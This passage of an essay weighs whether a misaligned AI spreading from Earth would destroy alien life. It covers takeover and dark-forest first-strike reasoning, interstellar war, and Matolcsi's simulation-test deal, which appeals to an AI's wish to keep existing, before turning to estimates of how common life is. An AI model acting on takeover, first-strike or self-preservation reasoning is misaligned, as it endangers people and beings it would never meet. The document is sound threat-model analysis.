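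Both have a point, but Christiano's case depends on a preference that nobody has shown an AI would have, and a sample of one species is weak evidence for it. Yudkowsky's argument shows only what follows if an AI lacks that preference, not how likely it is to lack it.

### Which arguments carry over to aliens

Yudkowsky's argument applies unchanged to aliens, because its only premise about humans is that the AI doesn't value them. Christiano's reasons for hope depend more on who the victims are. He thinks an AI might care a little about a civilization that created it, dealt with it, and seemed to be an important actor in the world. The inhabitants of an Earth twin would fit none of these descriptions. Any attachment to humans that an AI picked up from human writing wouldn't extend to them either.

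An AI that cared about weak beings in general would also care about aliens. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs trained on human culture to respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally, even "octopus people". Such an AI would make no special effort to create humans or octopus people, but it would avoid harming those it found. The training data contains no real aliens, but human writing has many invented ones, along with arguments for leaving them alone and plenty of stories about conquering them.

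Even then, the concern might not extend to every living planet. Christiano was writing about agents with preferences, which would include a Bronze Age society and perhaps a herd of animals, but hardly a film of microbes. One participant in the thread did claim a duty to bacteria, saying he would like them to go vegan and survive. He seems to have been at least half joking, but Soares worries about this kind of help, which remakes the creature to suit the helper's taste.

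Another commenter asked why someone afraid of spoiling aliens' lives couldn't leave them alone. This would be easier for an AI to do with aliens than with humans. An AI that took over Earth would already have disrupted human society and would have to decide what kind of society to restore. On an untouched planet, it would only have to stay away and make sure the planet still got light from its star.

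Several reasons to expect human deaths also get weaker with distance. Christiano thought humanity would most likely die because rival AIs were at war and couldn't risk any delay, or because a fairly weak AI had to kill people to win. By the time the probes reached another star, the AI would probably be past both stages. It would also lose little by working around the inhabitants. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, and at Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, that delay would lose it a quarter of one galaxy out of 20 billion.

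Soares's argument from rivalry partly applies to alien life. He thinks an AI would have reason to destroy humanity because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. An alien civilization with computers would pose the same threat, and one without them might pose it later. But another participant in the debate replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using less than a trillionth of its resources. Guarding a planet of animals would take even less effort, since they might need millions of years to become dangerous.

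Scientific value is the one argument for sparing life that seems stronger for aliens than for humans. The AI would already have humanity's libraries and genomes, but a separate origin of life would contain chemistry and history that it could not work out in advance. This would give it a reason to study the planet before mining it, but not necessarily a reason to spare it, because the AI could scan the planet, keep samples and then mine the rest. Its interest would also fade if life turned out to be common. A curious AI that highly valued the first living planet it found might place almost no value on the millionth.

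### Authors who expect the AI to leave life alone

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, thinks an AI from elsewhere that found a biological intelligence would probably see it as neither a threat nor a resource, and so would ignore it or study it. The paper's main result comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors to estimate how many detectable civilizations the Milky Way contains. De Visscher ran it 100,000 times with random inputs. In his basic version, AI was the dominant intelligence in the Milky Way in 48% of runs, biological intelligence was dominant in 16%, and neither existed in the other 36%.

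The simulation is not evidence for the claim about how the AI would behave. De Visscher adds that claim afterwards, in a section he calls speculative, to explain why nobody has seen such AIs. Even if the claim is true, the inhabitants might not be safe, because an AI could regard them as neither a threat nor a resource and still regard their star as a resource. His example is an AI that sets out to find habitable planets and make them suitable for its makers, and planets with life might well be among the first it changed.

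Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives two reasons to expect restraint: AIs that reproduce and compete would evolve to cooperate, as animals and societies have, and extra resources would eventually stop being worth acquiring. He defines diminishing returns as a benefit that grows more slowly than any root of the resources used, typically as their logarithm. Human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and he suggests that an AI with similar returns would have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies.

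With logarithmic returns, an AI would lose much less by sparing life. An AI with 10²² stars that gives up one in every thousand loses 0.1% of its utility if utility is proportional to the number of stars, but only about 0.002% if utility is the logarithm of that number. Because the loss isn't zero, the AI would still need a preference for sparing life, but a much weaker one would be enough.

An AI probably would not have such returns. People's needs level off because they have one body and one lifetime to satisfy. An AI that wanted as many copies of something as possible would value the last star as much as the first. Yudkowsky thinks that if training produced an AI with a hundred wants, at least one would probably have no limit, and that one want would be enough for the AI to use the whole Sun.

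The evidence for cooperation is even harder to apply to a helpless planet. Vallstrom's basic example is a pair of hunters who share food because each will sometimes come home with nothing. A planet without spaceflight has nothing to share with the AI. The experiment he cites that is closest to this situation is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. He reports that players give away a smaller share as the sum grows. He also cites evidence that people have become more considerate over the past few centuries, including towards other species, though they have also built factory farms in that period.

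For surface life, D seems likely to be well above one half if the AI uses its stars fully, because the planet would survive only if the AI had a particular kind of concern for it. For life under ice, D might be much lower. In either case, copies of one AI with the same goals would tend to spare living worlds everywhere or nowhere, so a D of 80% would mean something close to an 80% chance of losing nearly all of them, rather than a separate 80% risk for each planet.

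### Outcomes worse than destruction

An AI interested in aliens might do worse than kill them. It might keep a captive population going far longer than the species would have lasted in the wild, to study living specimens, and scientific curiosity alone would give it no reason to make them comfortable. Participants in the 2023 debates considered a milder fate for humans, in which an AI stores people's brain states and sells them to aliens, who might keep them in a zoo. The AI could also keep an alien species in a collection of its own. If the captives' lives were bad enough, V in the formula would be negative for them, and the harm would come from keeping them alive.

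The AI could also be cruel. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI that used a trillionth of its resources to protect the weak shouldn't use another trillionth to enjoy its enemies' suffering. Redwood Research thinks training on so much material about humans could give an AI particular preferences about them, some of them hostile, though it doubts this is a large factor. Aliens would be protected from that kind of hostility because they would be absent from the training data. They would also never have fought the AI, unless they tried to stop it when it arrived.

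Simulations could involve far more lives. An AI that expected to meet other civilizations, or AIs built by them, might try to predict their values by simulating how intelligent species evolve. Suppose its swarm could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a replay of 500 million years of animal evolution, neuron by neuron, took 10⁴⁸ operations. One replay would take about 12 days and would contain as many animal lives as Earth has had since the first large animals. Evolution depends so much on chance that the AI might run thousands of replays.

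Both of those numbers are guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The AI would also need a reason to ask the question, and answering it would have to require that much detail. A rough model of the environment and a close model of a few minds might be enough. The simulated animals would have to feel something, and nobody knows whether a computation can. Captivity is less speculative, since it requires only real animals and an AI with a reason to keep some, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is either. Simulated suffering also doesn't require aliens to exist, and an AI might have more reason to run the replays if it had found no living worlds to study.

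## Civilizations that could resist or bargain

The inhabitants of an Earth twin could do nothing about a swarm around their star. Other civilizations might fight the AI or make a deal with it, and how many could do so depends mostly on timing.

Suppose civilizations arise at random times over a billion years, and each takes between 10,000 and a million years to get from its first tools to superintelligence. An AI that arrived at a random time would find only one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 of them in that stage. The rest would be either at an earlier stage, with no means of defence, or far ahead. The fraction depends on where the count starts. Humans took roughly 10,000 years to get from farming to computers, but the oldest known stone tools are about three million years old, and counting from those gives about one in 300.

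Turchin suggests that the ages of civilizations could differ by five billion years. Probes travelling at a tenth of light speed take 1,000 years to cross 100 light years, so he puts the odds at one in five million that a neighbour at that distance has begun to travel but hasn't yet arrived here. He concludes elsewhere that an AI from Earth would kill potential and young civilizations but not mature ones, because they would already have their own AI.

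That is probably right about most civilizations, but it assumes that they all pass through the middle stage quickly. Suppose 99% of them spend 10,000 years there, and the other 1% decide never to build a superintelligence and stay for 100 million years. The average stay would then be about a million years, so the AI would find one civilization in 1,000 at that stage, and about 99% of those would be the cautious ones that had decided against building a superintelligence.

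A mature civilization might not be safe either. If it had stayed in its home system, it would have one star's energy to defend itself with, while an AI that had settled a thousand systems would have about a thousand times as much. That extra energy might be enough for the AI to win if technology has a limit and both sides have reached it. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, thinks there is no limit, in which case an older civilization might win with the energy of a single star.

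If the aliens had lost control of their own AI, they might have died long before the AI from Earth arrived. Turchin's condition would still be met, but only the aliens' AI would benefit.

### How much notice they would get

For a civilization D light years away, light from the launch would arrive D/b − D years before probes travelling at a fraction b of light speed:

notice = D × (1/b − 1) years

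Light from the AI's departure would reach a civilization before the AI did, which could give it time to prepare. For a civilization 100 light years away and an AI travelling at 80% of light speed, the gap would be 25 years. For one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, it would be about 280,000 years at 90% of light speed, roughly as long as our species has existed, and about 25,000 years at 99%.

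These figures count the warning time from the launch. If the AI first spent 31 years dismantling Mercury, and aliens recognized the work from its beginning, those 100 light years away would have 56 years of warning instead of 25. For aliens in Andromeda, the extra 31 years would make no difference. Beyond the Local Group, the expansion of space lengthens the warning time, and aliens in some galaxies would see the light although the probes could never reach them.

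A civilization would have to be watching the Sun to notice, though. From 100 light years away, the Sun is too faint for a human eye, so a Bronze Age society wouldn't see it go dark. Astronomers with good telescopes might see a star fade and start to glow in the infrared, but unless someone on Earth had sent an explanation, they would have to work out for themselves that this was a threat. Even then, 25 years might not be enough to build a defence. With 280,000 years, which is more than 20 times as long as humans have farmed, even a society that had just begun to farm could reach our level of technology with most of that time left.

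The AI's information would be out of date too. From Earth, it would see a planet 100 light years away as the planet was a century ago. Probes sent at once at 80% of light speed would take another 125 years to arrive, so the inhabitants would have had 225 years to develop beyond what the AI saw. If it had seen steam engines, its probes might find computers. For a planet on the far side of the Milky Way, the lag would be about 169,000 years. Turchin, drawing on work by Janne Korhonen, cites this lag as a reason a first strike would be risky for the attacker.

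An attacker could give its target less warning by sending weapons that don't have to brake. Turchin cites Korhonen's calculation that a 1,000 kg projectile at 99% of light speed would hit with the energy of 130 billion tons of TNT, or 20 times that of the world's nuclear arsenal. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released hundreds of times more energy, so the blast from one projectile would probably not wipe out a planet's inhabitants. But an AI with a swarm could send thousands.

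### Fear between unequal powers

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) starts from three motives for war that Thucydides and Hobbes identified: greed, fear and honour. Greed and fear are the easiest to imagine in an AI, although it might also fight to gain a reputation that would deter others.

The best-known argument from fear is the dark forest, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one might become strong before anyone notices. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, models this as a game to show why an alien AI might attack Earth. One civilization discovers another and can strike or wait. If it waits, the other can strike. The victim of a strike scores −1 and the attacker gains something, but both score zero if neither strikes. The second civilization would strike if it had the chance, so the first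 does better by striking at once.

The game assumes that every strike succeeds without any loss to the attacker. If strikes can fail, striking makes sense for a civilization that cares only about survival if the chance that a strike fails and provokes fatal retaliation is smaller than the chance that the other side would attack and win if left alone.

The chance of retaliation, r, is practically zero for a strike on a planet without spaceflight. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the inhabitants would become dangerous would give the AI a reason to strike, unless it had a safer way to control them, such as posting guards. For a civilization spread over millions of star systems, r might be close to one, because no single strike could destroy it. Weak civilizations are therefore in far more danger from dark forest reasoning than strong ones, although they could do the least harm.

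Lane expects an advanced civilization to be more patient. It would hide and station probes near young civilizations to learn from them, because a planet with its own biology and culture would keep producing information unavailable elsewhere. It would destroy a young civilization once that civilization became dangerous. An AI from Earth that followed this policy might leave a Bronze Age society alone for thousands of years, then kill its descendants soon after they invented computers.

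Lane also thinks such observers are probably already near Earth. If so, losing control of an AI here might provoke them to act, and the AI would never reach anyone else. But Lane expects the observers to be very good at hiding, so our failure to find them is little evidence either way. Guardians that nobody can detect are a poor reason to lower the estimate of S, the chance that the AI spreads.

### War and peace between expanding powers

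An AI that spread for long enough might meet another expanding power, probably at their frontiers, with many settled star systems behind each. Whether greed then led to war would depend partly on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

Defenders seem to have the advantage if the attacker wants to take territory. To capture a star, the attacker has to land something that still works. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would have to brake on the way in, and its exhaust would reveal it to defenders who could power their weapons with the star's whole output.

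Dust could stop a probe that came in at full speed. The defenders could fill a shell around their star, as far out as Earth is from the Sun, with grains weighing a billionth of a gram, at ten grains for each square centimetre of the shell. A probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre would then hit ten grains on average, and its chance of hitting none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. An asteroid 28 kilometres across would provide enough material, though the defenders would have to keep replacing grains that drifted away.

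Destroying an inhabited planet is easier than capturing it, because a heavy projectile could survive interstellar dust and a planet can't move out of its way. Living planets might be the most fragile things in a war between two AIs, since a swarm of energy collectors has no single point where a hit would destroy it all. Turchin suggests that such a war could involve artificial supernovae and directed gamma-ray bursts, which could kill life on planets that neither side was aiming at. He adds that astronomers have seen nothing of the kind.

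A defender could also threaten to ruin any territory it was about to lose. If an attack used up resources worth 5% of the territory's value, the defender would have to be able to destroy more than 95% of that value to make the attack unprofitable. The threat is fairly believable, because a defender that has already lost a star loses nothing more by wrecking it. But it would only deter attackers that wanted the territory's resources. An attacker acting out of fear would be glad to see its rival's resources destroyed. If the threat failed and the defender carried it out, any life in the disputed systems would probably die.

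Two AIs would usually do better to divide territory than to fight over it. Suppose they both want the same 100 galaxies, and a war would ruin 20 of them. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80, it expects 48 galaxies from war and should prefer an even split. If each puts its chances at 70%, it expects 56 and won't accept 50. They can't both be right, but both could overestimate their chances, because each would have old information about the other and a reason to exaggerate its own strength.

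*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the general point that even very intelligent agents can end up in conflict, although some deal would always have left both sides better off. They have to choose their strategies before they know the outcome, and the best choice under that uncertainty can still lead to war.

Misalignment wouldn't necessarily make war more likely. An AI that wanted only paperclips could bargain over galaxies as calmly as one that served humanity, and it would hold grudges only if doing so helped it make paperclips.

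Much of the fighting might also happen without anyone from Earth. In one simulation, civilizations appear at random places and spread at 80% of light speed. In about 1.7% of the space within Earth's reach, Earth's expansion raises the number of powers that would eventually arrive from one to two or more. Ord estimates that roughly 10 billion galaxies are in reach at that speed, so this is about 170 million galaxies, or 36% as much space as Earth's probes would be the first to reach.

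The result depends on a disputed estimate of how common civilizations are. It would be the same whether humans or an AI controlled the probes, since a human-led expansion at the same speed would reach the same places. The extra contested space therefore comes from expanding beyond Earth, and misalignment would add to the harm only if the AI behaved worse there than humans would have.

### Buying the safety of the weak

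Trade could protect worlds that cannot defend themselves. If one system in 1,000 had a living planet, the AI would give up only about three billionths of its total resources by sparing all of them. An alien civilization with as much territory as the AI could compensate it with the same share of its own resources. An AI indifferent to life should accept any offer worth more than what it gives up.

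A civilization willing to pay the AI to spare living planets would often come too late. It would meet the AI at the edge of the AI's expansion, after the AI had dismantled many of the living planets behind that edge. The civilization could still pay for planets the AI had not reached, but an AI that knew this might start threatening planets it would otherwise have ignored. The civilization would then need a way to pay for restraint without encouraging extortion.

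An AI that expected to meet buyers for alien life might keep living planets intact until it met one. It might instead keep only scans of the inhabitants to sell, because scans would use far fewer resources than a planet. Soares thinks an AI might do this with human brains.

### Fear of a stronger judge

The AI might also spare weaker civilizations in case it later met one strong enough to punish it. It could not rule out a civilization a billion years older than itself, which might treat newcomers as they had treated others. Bostrom has extended this idea to a "cosmic host" of powerful agents whose norms a new AI might do well to respect.

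Turchin makes a related suggestion based on functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If humans decide on this basis not to kill aliens, then aliens who reason the same way would also avoid endangering humans.

Both arguments need further assumptions before they protect anyone. The judge has to be able to find out what the AI did and has to care about the victims, but it might care more about whether the AI had kept its agreements with other powers. An AI that followed functional decision theory would spare the weak only if its decision was linked to someone else's in a way that got it more of what it wanted, and microbes don't make decisions that could be linked to the AI's in this way.

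The judge could also be running the AI's world as a simulation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that a civilization that solves the alignment problem should simulate many societies that are about to build an AI. An AI that takes over in one of these simulations passes the operators' test if it leaves the people alive and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, and does so before it can work out whether its world is real. The operators give it ten planets in the real universe if it passes and at most a server to run on if it fails.

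A real AI that had just taken over Earth would not know whether anyone was testing it in this way. Let p be the probability it gives to being in such a test. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is a test. If it values each planet equally, it should spare humanity when

10p > 1 − p

or when p is above one in eleven, about 9%. If p is lower, the operators can offer a larger reward. The incentive is stronger for an AI that mostly wants to go on existing, because one planet is worth little to it and being switched off would cost it everything.

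Matolcsi designed the deal for people on Earth, and in its present form it would not protect aliens. Once the AI had bound itself to leave humans alone, it could take the rest of the universe. Matolcsi also expects the AI to become more confident that its world is real as it expands, because simulating such a large world would hardly be worthwhile. By the time it reached an inhabited planet, it might no longer suspect that it was being tested.

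The bargaining civilizations would therefore have to ask at the start for a broader promise, one that covered every living world the AI might ever find. With life in one system in 1,000, the AI would again give up three billionths of its resources to keep that promise. If there were as many bargaining civilizations as misaligned AIs, all with equal territories, each civilization would have to offer slightly more than three billionths of its own resources. If misaligned AIs outnumbered them a thousand to one, that share would rise to three millionths. It seems they could still spare that much, if enough civilizations cared about strangers' planets to offer it.

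### Soares's reply

Soares doubts that mercy of this kind would achieve much. His first objection, which Matolcsi quotes, is that a 20% chance of solving alignment doesn't mean that 20% of the worlds branching off from ours will solve it. The outcome may already be nearly settled. If success from here required 75 lucky coin flips in a row, there would be about 4 × 10²² failed worlds for every successful one. Even if the successful worlds gave away all their matter, they would struggle to secure one star for the failed ones. Matolcsi replies that the resources could come from any civilization similar enough to ours, including ones whose history diverged from ours centuries ago.

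Soares also thinks that survivors would have trouble guessing what a particular AI wanted. Matolcsi answers that this problem doesn't arise in a simulation, because the operators can examine the AI directly. Soares adds that survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi replies that many people, including him, would give up a few planets to save a world like their own.

In a separate exchange, Soares compared the scheme to an insurance pool that takes in a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. He argued that competent civilizations would have better uses for the resources they set aside for insurance, such as a deal with an AI that rogues at home might release. Another participant replied that even if only one in a thousand civilizations in our position succeeded, the successful ones could still cover the others, because leaving people alive takes so few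 resources. Soares thought other possibilities, such as aliens buying stored brain states, would matter more than the scheme, though he didn't claim it would achieve nothing.

A further objection is more serious for aliens than for humans. Soares sees no particular reason to expect whoever runs a simulation to reward kindness rather than the efficient pursuit of the AI's own goals. Matolcsi answers that an AI on Earth would naturally think of humanity's successful descendants, who would have an obvious reason to reward it for sparing humans. But it wouldn't know whether the aliens it had yet to meet had luckier relatives, or what those relatives would want.

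Matolcsi hopes that a future AI will read his post and take it as evidence that some humans would compensate an AI for sparing humanity. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tells such an AI directly that exterminating humanity is against its interests. An AI that believed both would have a reason to leave Earth alone, but neither the offer nor Turchin's headline claim mentions planets inhabited by aliens.

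## How many living worlds and civilizations may be in reach

The density of living worlds determines how much life a misaligned AI could destroy, and how much it would give up by sparing all of them. The density of places where spacefaring civilizations begin determines how many powers could stop the AI, and how many would have taken the same worlds anyway.

Living worlds can be common even if spacefaring civilizations are rare. Suppose one star in 1,000 has a living planet, and one living planet in 10¹⁵ eventually produces a spacefaring civilization. With 10²² stars within reach, the AI could find 10¹⁹ living worlds, but only about 10,000 of them would produce potential rivals. The Milky Way has roughly 10¹¹ stars, so it would contain 100 million living worlds and almost certainly no other spacefaring civilization. Astronomers searching the Galaxy for huge engineering projects would find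 none, even though microbes were common.

### How easily life begins

Earth is the only world known to have life. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate that life appeared about 400 million years after Earth became habitable, with a range of 200 to 800 million. They expect Earth to stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years. Life therefore began early in the time available, which seems to suggest that it begins easily.

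Life's early start on Earth is weak evidence that life is common, because we could hardly have observed a late start. Evolution took about four billion years to get from the first microbes to people. If life had started two billion years later, Earth would probably have become uninhabitable before people evolved. Observers would tend to find that life began early on their own planet even if it began on only one planet in a trillion.

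In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping estimated how much evidence remains after allowing for this effect. Using the oldest accepted microfossils, he found that life's early start on Earth favours the view that life begins quickly over the view that it begins slowly by a factor of at least 2.8. Disputed traces of carbon in older zircon crystals would raise the factor to 8.7. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should therefore give the quick start a probability of about 74%, or 90% with the zircons, but someone who began at 1% should rise only to about 3%. Kipping also found odds of three to two that intelligence is rare. His analysis applies to planets with conditions like the early Earth's, and nobody knows how common those are.

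A second origin of life would be much better evidence, and one of two tentative leads is Cheyava Falls, a rock in an ancient river valley on Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from it in 2024. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots of iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. The rover's science team called this a potential biosignature in 2025, but could not rule out chemistry without life. The sample is still on Mars, and laboratories on Earth would probably have to settle the question. Even if they found signs of life, it might have travelled between Earth and Mars on a meteorite, in either direction. If life had instead begun independently on two planets around one star, it would be very hard to believe that living worlds are rare.

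The other possible sign of life, also unconfirmed, comes from K2-18b, a planet about 124 light years away. In April 2025 a team at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas in its atmosphere. On Earth, both gases come mostly from living things. Other teams soon reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant sign of either gas.

If life can travel between stars, for instance inside comets, living worlds might be clustered. Life from one origin could spread through a galaxy over a few billion years while neighbouring galaxies stayed lifeless. We would then probably find ourselves in a galaxy full of life, because such galaxies would produce most observers. The Milky Way might therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the reachable universe.

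### From microbes to civilizations

The best-known argument that civilizations are rare is the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is an evolutionary change that would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. If a planet has to pass n such steps within a time T, its chance of success is proportional to

Tⁿ

If evolving a civilization takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce one. The same mathematics describes cancer, where a single cell usually has to collect six or seven unlikely mutations. Any one cell will almost certainly never collect them all, but a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

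On the few planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps take equally long on average, even if some are much harder than others. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and there are n hard steps, each step takes about T / (n + 1), and about the same amount of time remains after the last one. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n from Earth's history, taking T as about 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion habitable years Earth has left suggest about four steps, and the 400 million years before life appeared suggest about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle value, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

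In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied similar reasoning to particular transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells and intelligence. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. If life elsewhere needs similar transitions, intelligent life would be exceptionally rare.

Hanson and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps had occurred. Daniel Mills and colleagues published one in 2025. They argue that a transition that seems to have happened only once might have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the first one. They also think some transitions may not have been possible until the environment changed. Animals need oxygen, for example, and Earth's air had little of it for most of the planet's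 history. In that case, humans appeared roughly when conditions allowed it, and their appearance didn't require a series of lucky accidents.

Mills and colleagues weaken the case for hard steps without showing that the steps were easy. Their argument matters most for estimating the density of civilizations. If microbes appear easily but the later steps are hard, the reachable universe could hold a vast number of living worlds and very few civilizations. If the later steps are easy too, civilizations should be common, which makes it harder to explain why none has arrived here.

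### The Drake equation with its uncertainty included

Most estimates of the number of civilizations use the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the shares of these that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a civilization stays detectable. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this practice created much of the puzzle over why we see no other civilizations.

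"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses nine made-up factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to illustrate the mistake of multiplying best guesses. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which gives one civilization per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of its having none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few factors are sometimes very low together, which the best guesses don't reflect.

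For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range. The widest by far was for the share of habitable planets on which life begins, which they calculated as

share with life = 1 − exp(−λVt)

Here t is the time available for life to begin, V is the volume of suitable material on the planet and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit volume. Sandberg and colleagues thought t was uncertain by three orders of magnitude and V by at least twenty, because life might need a thin film of warm material with unusual concentrations of chemicals. They thought λ was even more uncertain, because if the first living system had to come together by random search, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the number of parts it needed, and nobody knows that number. They treated the total uncertainty as at least 200 orders of magnitude.

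"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a mean of 27 million civilizations in the Milky Way but a median of only 0.32. The mean is so high because a few combinations of optimistic parameter values dominate it. The paper then updates these results on several versions of the Fermi observation, which is that we have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

| Evidence included | Chance we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance we are alone in the observable universe | Median share of habitable planets with life |
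|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 64% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 9% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| No civilization has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The apparent rarity of even microbes in the last column depends on where Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty. They let the share of living planets that develop intelligence vary only between one in 1,000 and one, and they counted a planet as living only if its life could evolve further. Finding no sign of other civilizations therefore lowered their estimate of the share of planets with life, the factor with the most room to fall. If they had assumed that microbes arise easily and put that uncertainty on the later steps instead, finding no civilizations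 would barely have changed their estimate of the number of living worlds.

One critic objects that the result depends almost entirely on this one distribution for life's origin. When he replaced it with a range based on published estimates, like those used for the other factors, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 38% to about 0.004%. With his own preferred values, that chance was practically zero, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was 6%. He also points out that a fraction can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so adding uncertainty nearly always makes life look rarer. Even discovering an alternative chemistry for life, which would give life another way to begin, could make it look rarer.

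That last point is a fair complaint about the method. But the critic's preferred range for life's origin, from one planet in 100 to every planet, relies on a 2002 estimate that Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis based on how early life began on Earth. They started by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so before considering any evidence they gave only a 0.1% chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in 1,000. Ruling out a nearly empty universe would require showing that life's origin isn't extremely improbable, and nobody has done that yet. The exact figure of 38% deserves little trust, but the criticism doesn't refute the broader claim that we might well be alone.

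### What our own existence tells us

Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from the fact that we exist. Whether to draw one is disputed, and the answer can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers like us that would exist if it were true. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers in our class who actually exist. We can compare two hypotheses about a large region of space, each starting with a 50% probability, and count civilizations instead of individual observers for simplicity. The "other" civilizations might be ones that arise much later, around longer-lived stars.

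| | Civilizations are rare | Civilizations are common |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations like ours | 1 | 1,000 |
| Other civilizations | 1 | 9,000 |
| Weight under SIA | 1 | 1,000 |
| Weight under SSA | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Probability under SIA | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Probability under SSA | 83% | 17% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the second hypothesis because it has 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours the first because a randomly chosen civilization is more likely to be like ours under that hypothesis. If the reference class included only civilizations like ours, SSA would leave both hypotheses at 50%, since at least one such civilization exists under each.

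Both rules have awkward features. SIA lets people become almost certain that the universe is crowded without looking at it. Conclusions drawn from SSA depend on the choice of reference class, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one.

SIA does not favour crowding without limit, because a universe with too many spacefaring civilizations would have no room left for us. Olson has modelled this with civilizations that appear at random and spread in all directions at the same speed, like bubbles in boiling water. Let x be the average number of them that would have reached a given place by now. The share of space still empty is then e⁻ˣ. The number of civilizations like ours is proportional to x, since more origins mean more civilizations, and also to the share of space where they can still appear. If every order of magnitude was equally likely at the start, SIA gives each one a weight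 of

x × e⁻ˣ

The weight is about 0.001 when x is 0.001, rises to 0.37 when x is 1, and falls to 0.0005 when x is 10. The most probable density is therefore the one at which, on average, one spacefaring civilization would already have reached us. Without SIA, the weight is e⁻ˣ, which is close to 1 for every low density. The absence of visitors then rules out a crowded universe, but we can't determine from it whether the nearest spacefaring civilization began a billion light years away or far beyond the observable universe.

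### Spacefaring civilizations as a deadline

Hanson and colleagues start from a different puzzle, the question of why humanity appeared so early, and get a similar density. If civilizations need several hard steps, most of them should appear on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth, such as those around small, dim stars that can burn for trillions of years. Over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and also no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

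"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains humanity's early appearance by proposing that spacefaring civilizations, which it calls "grabby", will soon fill the universe and stop others from appearing. A civilization that arises in unoccupied space must do so before then, which would make our date fairly typical.

Hanson and colleagues' model of spacefaring civilizations has three inputs. They estimate the number of hard steps, the unlikely transitions needed for such a civilization to evolve, from Earth's history. They estimate how often these civilizations appear by assuming that humanity arose at a typical time for one to begin. They infer how fast the civilizations expand from the fact that we see none of them. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies,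 and that we could meet one 200 million to two billion years from now.

If each civilization got a share in that range, roughly 300 to 100,000 civilizations would divide the 10 billion galaxies that Earth could reach at 80% of light speed. Those figures describe only the second density. Hanson and colleagues do not estimate how many planets have life that never leaves them.

They also consider "quiet" civilizations, which stay small. In their middle case, we should expect one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 stay quiet for each one that spreads. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, the ratio would have to be more than ten million for us to expect one to be active there now.

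If other civilizations resemble ours, the argument that a misaligned AI could spread from Earth limits this ratio. With made-up chances of 10% for an AI takeover and 50% for the AI spreading afterwards, one civilization in 20 would release an AI that spreads. There would then be at most about 20 civilizations for each one that spreads, and the expected number of other civilizations in the Galaxy's whole past would be about 0.002. Someone who thinks that civilizations often lose control of an AI that spreads should therefore expect very few civilizations nearby for our own AI to harm. This argument doesn't limit the number of worlds that have only microbes or animals, because those worlds release no AIs.

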